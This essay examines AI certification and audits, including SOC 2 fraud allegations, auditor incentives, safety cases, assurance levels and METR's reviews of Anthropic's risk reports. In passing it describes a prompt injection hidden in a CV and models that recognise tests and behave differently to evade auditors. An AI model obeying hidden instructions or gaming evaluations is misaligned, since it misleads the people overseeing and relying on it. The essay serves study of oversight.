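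A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, and RINA has denied responsibility. Auditors cannot be expected to foresee arson, but they can check whether a factory's doors open, and a factory needs usable exits however a fire starts.

This failure differs from the gap between information security and fairness because SA8000 did cover the danger that killed people, and it takes little inference to get from "the workplace is safe" to "the exits are usable". If the exits were already unusable when the inspectors came, the certificate was false on a very important point. If the managers locked them afterwards, the certificate was out of date within three weeks, so premise 5 failed.

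The fire shows that a factory can be extremely dangerous even when an established body has recently certified it on exactly the right subject, but one factory cannot show how often SA8000 certificates are false. The American studies do not rule out such cases, because they report average effects. A group of workplaces can have a fifth fewer injuries than its peers and still include one where hundreds of people could die.

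### What carries over to AI

OHSAS 18001 reduced injuries by 20%, but that doesn't show that ISO/IEC 42001 would reduce harm from AI by as much. Procedures for learning from mistakes work less well when companies can't see the mistakes. Companies can count workplace injuries, and managers soon hear about them. But when Alder's tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant rarely learns why, and neither Alder nor the employer finds out how well she would have done the job.

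Factories also change more slowly than software. A company that puts a guard on a dangerous machine can expect the guard to still work next year, whereas retraining a model may bring back a fault that its makers had corrected. ISO/IEC 42001 also gives companies considerable freedom to decide which harms to measure and how much to tolerate.

The evidence on who seeks certification is easier to apply. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, and its first holders may be unusually careful companies, as TRUSTe's first members seem to have been. If large customers start to demand the certificate, and consultants learn to obtain it cheaply, the average holder could get worse even if the standard stays the same. A buyer should therefore be wary of a reputation the certificate earned when few companies had it.

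Researchers could test whether certification is linked to fewer wrongful rejections by comparing hiring tools from vendors that obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates with tools from similar vendors that did not. They could run the same CVs through both groups' tools before and after the first group was certified. If the certified vendors' tools were already better before certification, the certificate would be useful to buyers. If those tools also improved more than the others, that would suggest the standard itself does some good.

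### The leaked Delve reports

Premise 6 came under public scrutiny in March 2026. Delve, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and other audits. In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of its clients to say that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports had been publicly accessible and that the reports were fraudulent. On 19 March, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous author who worked for one of those clients, published *Delve*, a long analysis of the leaked files.

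DeepDelver alleged that Delve produced SOC 2 reports from one template. One stock sentence, about software that scans employees' devices, appeared in 493 of 494 files, many of which were drafts. The most widely repeated figure, that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical, overstates this finding. Accountants commonly reuse wording, so a shared sentence is weak evidence of fraud.

The test results are harder to explain. Of the 494 files, 259 were Type II reports, in which the accountant tests whether controls worked over a period. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that certain controls could not be tested because the company had had no security incident, no significant change in the roles of its key staff and no lost customers to trigger them.

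If each company independently had a 90% chance of losing no customers during its period, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be about one in 700 billion. Even at 99%, it would be only 7%. Copied text is a much more likely explanation than coincidence. DeepDelver also reported that some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied a description of its system.

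After the December email, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that the claims were false, the files were drafts and there was "no impact to the validity of your audit report". In a later statement quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026), the company wrote, "We have never signed an audit report", and said that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports.

This defence, even if true, doesn't settle whether the accountants did any testing. A software company may legitimately supply a template if an independent accountant then does the tests and replaces whatever is wrong. The leaked files are good evidence that somebody filled in results in advance. To find out whether testing followed, an investigator would have to compare the drafts with the signed reports and read the accountants' working papers.

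A certificate can also be false because the client knowingly accepts inaccurate documents. According to DeepDelver's account of being a client, the platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings, and the client accepted documents it knew to be inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them. When customers later asked about security measures that did not exist, staff kept quiet. If this account is accurate, the client was both a victim of bad certification and a participant in it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally liable.

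Infinity Compliance reports that Delve has since parted ways with the startup investor Y Combinator. AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, responded with a notice about allegations against a compliance vendor. According to Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, AICPA said it would act against its members if the auditors involved turned out to be unlicensed or to have broken professional standards. This did not resolve any questions about Delve's reports.

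AICPA also changed peer review, in which an accountant periodically examines a sample of another firm's engagements. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) does not name Delve, but it describes the same pattern. Under the new guidance, examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, and reviewers who see warning signs may compare about five engagements. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not adapt them to each client, the work does not meet professional standards.

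Comparing reports from different vendors is sensible because a copied report can look perfectly good by itself. An employer with only one report is unlikely to notice the copying, but one considering twenty vendors could check their reports against each other. If two unrelated companies had identical test results, the employer would have reason to ask the accountant for an explanation.

### LiteLLM

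In the same month, attackers compromised the software package of LiteLLM, a tool that lets developers use many companies' language models through a single interface. LiteLLM's makers had obtained their security certificates through Delve. After the incident, they left Delve for its competitor Vanta, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*, a profile on a jobs site.

The attack alone does not prove that LiteLLM's certificates were worthless. LiteLLM might have lacked the controls that the certificates described, in which case they were false, or it might have had every control and the attackers got in anyway. Security controls make attacks harder and rarer, but no honest auditor promises that they will stop every attack.

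Bayes' rule shows how much the attack should lower a reader's confidence in the certificate. Suppose that one in five certificates obtained in a certain way is false, and that in a given year attackers succeed against 5% of companies with false certificates and 2% of companies with true ones. After a successful attack, the chance that the company's certificate was false rises from 20% to 38%. That is a good reason to investigate, but the certificate would still more likely be true than false. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for Delve's clients. A year without a successful attack is only weak evidence that a company's certificate is true, because 95% of companies with false certificates would also avoid one.

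The two explanations call for different remedies. If an auditor approved controls that did not exist, buyers need better auditors. If the controls existed but failed, a stricter audit of them would not have helped, and the company needs stronger controls or a way to limit the damage. An investigator could start with the weakness the attackers used, then check whether any certified control was supposed to address it and whether anyone had tested that control.

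### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most certification schemes, the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor. A certifier that fails a client may lose it to a more lenient competitor. TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from those it turned away. Edelman notes that TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints from users since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

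Reputation should limit this, since a company gains nothing by buying a certificate that everyone knows is worthless. But reputation works as a check only if buyers pay attention. DeepDelver found that many large customers never opened the SOC 2 report and only recorded that it existed. This gives vendors a reason to buy the cheapest report. Strict vetting also takes more resources. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it eventually stopped accepting new ones.

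Vendors of compliance software also have an interest in the result. Before DeepDelver's article appeared, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘Fast and Easy’ Threaten SOC Credibility* (2026) had warned about aggressive marketing by dozens of these vendors. The journal's *SOC engagements* (2026) describes how a vendor can pressure an accountant by supplying most of the accountant's clients, selling the examination as part of a package, controlling the fee or imposing a deadline. An accountant who depends on one vendor for business has a strong reason to pass that vendor's customers. The AICPA's ethics code requires accountants to decline the work if they cannot reduce this pressure to an acceptable level.

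The same article lists the promise of a "100% pass rate" among the advertising that the code may prohibit. Such a promise should worry buyers even if it is honest. If every applicant passes, whether sound or unsound, a certificate shows only that the vendor applied.

The best evidence that incentives affect auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. Even so, an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors were presumably inventing them.

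Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the factories in each region for a new system with four parts:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it;
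- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements;
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also sent engineers to a random sample of the factories under the old system to check their audits. They found that 29% of the audits falsely reported emissions as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report, which would bring the figure down to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference was not just due to the new system having better auditors.

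Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations under the new system. The dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report, made the largest cuts.

Cutting false reports of compliance from 29 to 6 per 100 readings would greatly increase how confident a reader should be in a good result. Suppose 60 of every 100 readings are truly within the limit and auditors report all of those correctly. A reader who sees a report of compliance should be 67% confident in it if there are 29 false reports, and 91% confident if there are 6. The auditors' qualifications and the legal limit are the same in both cases.

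Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Gujarat's old system was also particularly bad. Before the experiment, the regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that its reports were unreliable. A scheme with more careful auditors would have less room to improve.

Some of the method would suit AI. Employers who buy hiring tools could pay into a common fund that assigns a laboratory to each vendor, and a second laboratory could repeat a fifth of the tests without notice. This would work for measuring, for example, what share of suitable applicants with career gaps a tool rejects, provided both laboratories used the same version and the same CVs. It would be harder for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company considered applicants' interests carefully enough, and paying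 auditors to agree could lead them to avoid difficult judgements.

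## What broader assurance frameworks can cover

Better-paid auditors would make the employer's four documents more trustworthy, but the employer would still need a wider assessment to learn anything about the rankings. Options include questionnaires that assess a product one property at a time, a standard for AI agents, structured arguments called safety cases, and audits of a whole company. They differ in how much they cover and how thoroughly the assessor checks.

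### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. To give reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, though not impossible, and then state an opinion outright, such as that the controls worked. To give limited assurance, they do less, mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and say only that they saw no sign that the controls failed. Brundage and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear power also use the idea of reasonable assurance.

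A test that finds no serious mistakes is stronger evidence if it was more thorough. Suppose a laboratory runs 30 randomly chosen CVs through Alder's tool and finds no serious mistakes. Even if the tool made serious mistakes on 9.5% of CVs, the laboratory would have a 5% chance of seeing none, because 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. If it found none in 300 CVs, it could rule out any rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Neither result covers kinds of CV missing from the pool, such as those with foreign diplomas.

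A SOC 2 report gives reasonable assurance about a narrow subject, while a two-week review of whether a tool is "responsible" can give only limited assurance about a broad one. A buyer who has both may assume that questions the accountant never examined were checked as thoroughly as those in the SOC 2 report.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue and an art installation

The Fraunhofer catalogue works like a long questionnaire about one AI application. The assessor rates how much protection the application needs in each of the six dimensions, collects documents and test results for each criterion, and uses them to argue that the system meets that criterion. Because the assessor examines the product itself, a good result does not depend on premise 4.

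*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes a trial of the catalogue, published in January 2026, on an art installation called RIOT. A visitor watches a film while a webcam records her face. Software classifies her expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film changes to match. An earlier assessment had found gaps in the original software, which nobody maintained any longer, so the researchers rebuilt it and improved it until it met the criteria.

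The rebuilt model was right 53.9% of the time, about twice as often as guessing. But its average confidence in its answers was only 27%, close to the 25% that an even split across the four emotions would give. The researchers also measured entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its confidence evenly. The model scored 1.38 out of a maximum of 1.386, so it was choosing its answers by tiny margins. The accuracy figures in the original documentation did not show this.

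The improved model reached 68.2% accuracy, above the researchers' minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 78.7%. The researchers count the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability. But if 78.7% is an average over all the model's answers, the model is now overconfident, because only 68.2% of its answers are correct.

Accuracy was nearly 70% for white faces, 67% for Asian faces and 62% for African-American faces, a gap that the researchers judged acceptable. Other software had assigned the faces to these groups, so the groups are approximate. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 45.6%, below the 60% minimum. The model still passed because the minimum applied only to average accuracy. The researchers could not find more training images of old people, who were not the installation's main audience. They state that the problem would need to be fixed before the model was used for other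 purposes.

That decision is reasonable for an art show but would be a bad one for a care home. Readers of the paper can judge it for themselves because they can see the figure, which a certificate marked "passed" would not show.

The researchers assessed their own work on two of the six dimensions. For lack of time, they left out others that carried the same medium risk. The results also don't show where people may legally use the model. Since February 2025, the EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes, so a model with the same test results could be legal to use in one setting and illegal in another.

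The catalogue was most useful during development. It led the researchers to look for data on age and race that the first version lacked, and the accompanying tests exposed the low confidence. Alder could use it the same way, and an employer could then ask for the completed questionnaire instead of the verdict.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents launched in 2025 by the AI Underwriting Company, a startup that combines standards with insurance. Its six parts cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. A certificate lasts a year. An auditor reviews the vendor's policies and controls, and at least once a quarter outside testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts, produce harmful content, or misuse its tools.

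Repeated testing can catch faults introduced by a later version. The tests also cover faults a security audit could easily miss. For example, an applicant might hide a line of white text in her CV telling the model to rank her first. She has not broken into anything, so Alder's access controls would not stop her. A tester who tried the same trick would find out whether it works.

The link with insurance gives insurers a financial reason to care whether certified agents behave well, but only where bad behaviour causes losses that someone can claim for. An applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks last, for example, will probably never know, and so will not sue.

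The six parts are also narrower than their names suggest. The "society" part covers misuse for cyberattacks and for weapons that could cause mass harm, but not the effects on a labour market when most employers use the same few agents. The standard also sets no limit on the share of suitable applicants with career gaps that a hiring agent may reject, so the employer would still need to ask Alder for that figure.

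### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms write them after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The developer states a top claim, divides it into sub-claims, and attaches evidence to each. The developer then explains why the sub-claims together establish the top claim, an explanation that a collection of certificates doesn't provide.

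The top claim for Alder's hiring tool might be that the September version is acceptably safe and ethical for ranking English-language CVs for this employer's office jobs, with a recruiter deciding whom to interview. The table assumes that all four of Alder's documents are genuine and cover the tool.

| Sub-claim | Evidence among the four documents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot easily read applicants' files or alter the rankings | SOC 2 report, if it is a recent Type II | A test for instructions hidden in CVs |
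| Applicants' personal data is in careful hands | Privacy certificate | The employer's own handling of the files |
| Alder had permission to use its training material | Licensed-data certificate | Little |
| Suitable applicants have a similar chance of an interview, whatever their sex, ethnicity, age or career gaps | None | A measure, a limit, and a test at the real cut-off |
| These claims hold for the version now in use | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, as evidence of a procedure for changes | The test report for the September version |
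| Recruiters notice and correct bad rankings | None | A trial with the employer's own recruiters |
| The tool has no other serious way to do harm | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, as evidence that Alder assesses impacts | The impact assessment, and an outsider to look for omissions |

The licensed-data certificate almost proves its sub-claim, the SOC 2 report strongly supports another, and the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate weakly supports two. None of the four documents supports the claim about a similar chance of an interview, which applicants would care about most. Alder also cannot prove the sub-claim about recruiters, because the employer decides how its staff use the rankings.

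The employer can estimate where more evidence would help. The top claim holds only if all seven sub-claims do. Suppose the employer is 95% confident in six of them and 50% confident in the one about equal chances. Its confidence in the top claim cannot be more than 50%, and is 37% if the sub-claims are independent. In that case, another security certificate that raised confidence in the security sub-claim from 95% to 99% would raise confidence in the top claim to 38%. A fairness test that raised confidence in the equal-chances sub-claim from 50% to 80% would raise it to 59%.

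These numbers are invented, and real confidence is rarely so precise. But with this structure, a vendor can't make up for a missing fairness test by adding a fourth or fifth certificate on something else.

A safety case can also be flawed. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people aboard died. An official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the Nimrod had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. They missed the danger that the inquiry blamed for the fire.

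Developers usually write their own safety cases, so the same temptation exists in AI. One remedy is to have an outsider look for evidence that would defeat each sub-claim. For Alder's tool, the outsider might add a three-year gap to the old CVs of fifty successful employees and see how far those CVs fall in the rankings.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with the evaluator METR, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove and there is no settled method for measuring whether a system would try to escape human control. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

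This objection has less force against the hiring case, because we can measure how often a tool rejects suitable people with career gaps once somebody has decided who counts as suitable. The objection is strong against the sub-claim that a model has no hidden tendency to cause a catastrophe.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable systems. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether favorable or unfavorable. An audit at a high level could therefore leave little doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

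| Level | Duration | Typical access | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of one system, and a little internal information about it | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, safety cases, records of decisions, interviews with staff | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and internal communications about safety | Possibly early 2027 |
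| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

The estimates for the upper two levels assumed large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

At AAL-1, the auditor largely relies on what the company says. A typical finding is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could miss abilities that take skill to bring out, systems that nobody mentioned, and any differences between the company's documents and what its staff do.

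An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the model being audited is the one customers use, and interviews staff about how they make decisions in practice. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but they would not expose a well-planned fraud. The auditor also has to assume that the sampled areas resemble the rest.

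At AAL-3, auditors can examine all of the company's activities and watch major training runs and releases as they happen. Someone other than the company pays them. The remaining danger is a deception elaborate enough to corrupt the monitoring itself. AAL-4 would address that danger by using several independent teams. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Even then, an evasion technique nobody had imagined might succeed.

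They estimate, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the upper levels. A leading developer can easily afford this, but a vendor of Alder's size probably cannot. For much less, an assessor could use the most useful AAL-2 method, which is to repeat a sample of Alder's own tests.

Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or would benefit from demand for assessments, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. This doesn't make the levels wrong. Brundage and his co-authors are unusually frank about what each kind of audit would miss, and a buyer can use the levels to question any auditor's report.

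### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case. It makes eight claims to argue that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One is that the models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also claims to have considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report lists weaknesses in this argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

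Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

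A conclusion that depends on limited capability holds only while capability remains limited. If the next model is more capable, the reviewers' agreement about the July models would provide little assurance about it, and Anthropic would need better evidence for its claims about alignment and safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. To use invented figures, if those methods would produce a verdict of "low risk" 95% of the time when risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, a reader who began 80% confident that risk was low should be only 83% confident after the verdict. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

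Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models for the review, so they had less access than even an AAL-1 audit provides. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but the public cannot know whether a company with a veto has blocked other reviews.

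The terms have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto the analysis METR publishes.

METR had deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but the deeper access led it to think they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

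The public, however, saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. Readers still have to trust its judgement on the central points, which Cotra wants to avoid. She argues that published evidence lets outside scientists check the evaluators and lets rival companies copy safety methods that work. The redactions show how hard it is to publish evidence that might also help rivals build more powerful models.

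Reviewers can also improve the argument they assess. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and then issued an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. An auditor who could only pass or fail the report would have had less influence on its contents.

### Four proposals for institutions

METR needed Anthropic's permission for all of this work. The four 2026 proposals below would make outside assessment more regular, but none has legal force.

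The FRONTIER Act is a federal bill, so it binds nobody unless Congress passes it. Anthropic drafted its own version, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers it stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others. He was not convinced that it would be better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Any federal act that replaces stricter state rules is open to the same objection. A law requiring audits would also run into Cotra's problem, because Congress cannot supply a method for measuring the risk.

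California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must include how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require them to hire any.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit standards body for the audit industry, an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The proposed body would write standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A voluntary standard called AEF-1 already contains some suitable rules, including one that an evaluator's payment must not depend on the result.

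Few people outside the AI companies and their assessors know enough to write such standards, so the industry might end up setting the rules for its own inspection. Government approval would help if officials had the expertise to know when to refuse it. Standards written too early could also make today's weak tests the official definition of safety.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further on who chooses the auditor. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This resembles the Gujarat experiment, where assigning auditors and paying them centrally were part of a package of changes that made their reports much more honest.

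Joining would be voluntary, however, whereas Gujarat's factories had to take part, and companies with a lot to hide would have little reason to join. The proposal also responds to recent Supreme Court decisions that weakened the independence of federal agencies, and a new federal clearinghouse might face the same political pressure as those agencies. While good auditors are scarce, neutral assignment could also give a company one who does not understand its systems.

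The White House accord is the only one of the four that companies have accepted. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September; Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The original text contained no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some in early December.

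By 31 December, each company in the AI safety accord is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a news report that calls the accord nonbinding.

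Hiring an auditor is a smaller commitment than completing an audit, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The published deadlines also don't specify how much access the auditors will get or what the public will see. The auditors are due a month before the internal standards they could audit against, which is an odd order. The companies will write those standards themselves, and presumably choose and pay the auditors too.

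The pledge may still be useful. A company that publicly promised to hire an auditor will find it awkward not to, and one that falsely told customers it had done so could face a claim for deception. If the auditors publish their scope, access and level of assurance, outsiders will be able to compare the six companies for the first time. If they publish only that an audit took place, readers won't know what was checked or how thoroughly, much as when a company puts "ISO certified" on its home page.

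### What remains outside

An assessor who examines one system or company can miss harm that many of them cause together. If ten employers use different hiring tools that make errors independently, and each tool wrongly rejects a suitable applicant 20% of the time, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same tool and it treats her the same way each time, the chance is 20%. An audit of any one employer would find the same error rate in both cases, so someone has to study the whole labour market to see the difference.

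Brundage and colleagues include social effects, such as users becoming addicted to a system, among the risks an auditor should consider. An auditor can investigate such effects inside one company more easily than the effect of AI on wages or elections. Anthropic limited its risk report to catastrophic risks, so it did not cover job losses.

Unforeseen uses create a different kind of gap. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to predict where people will use or misuse an AI system, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. The safety case for Alder's tool covers ranking applicants. If the employer later uses it on the CVs of existing staff to decide whom to dismiss, none of the fairness evidence applies, and Alder may not know. Alder can state the limits clearly in the safety case, but the employer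 has to respect them.

Giving auditors more access does not settle disputes about values. An AAL-4 auditor could establish almost beyond doubt that Alder's tool has an impact ratio of 0.87 for women, but people could still disagree about whether 0.87 is fair and whether the impact ratio is the right measure. A safety case can at least show who chose the measure and why, so that people who disagree can respond to specific reasons.

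Current methods are limited in detecting deception, though better ones may help. Auditors at the two levels that were meant to be practical by now cannot rule out that a company has hidden a training run or prepared misleading records. They also have trouble with models that behave differently when they recognise a test. AAL-2 auditors would look for this behaviour, partly by examining a model's internal workings, but it is hard to detect. The auditors whom the six companies are due to hire by 31 December will therefore have to accept a good deal that they cannot verify.
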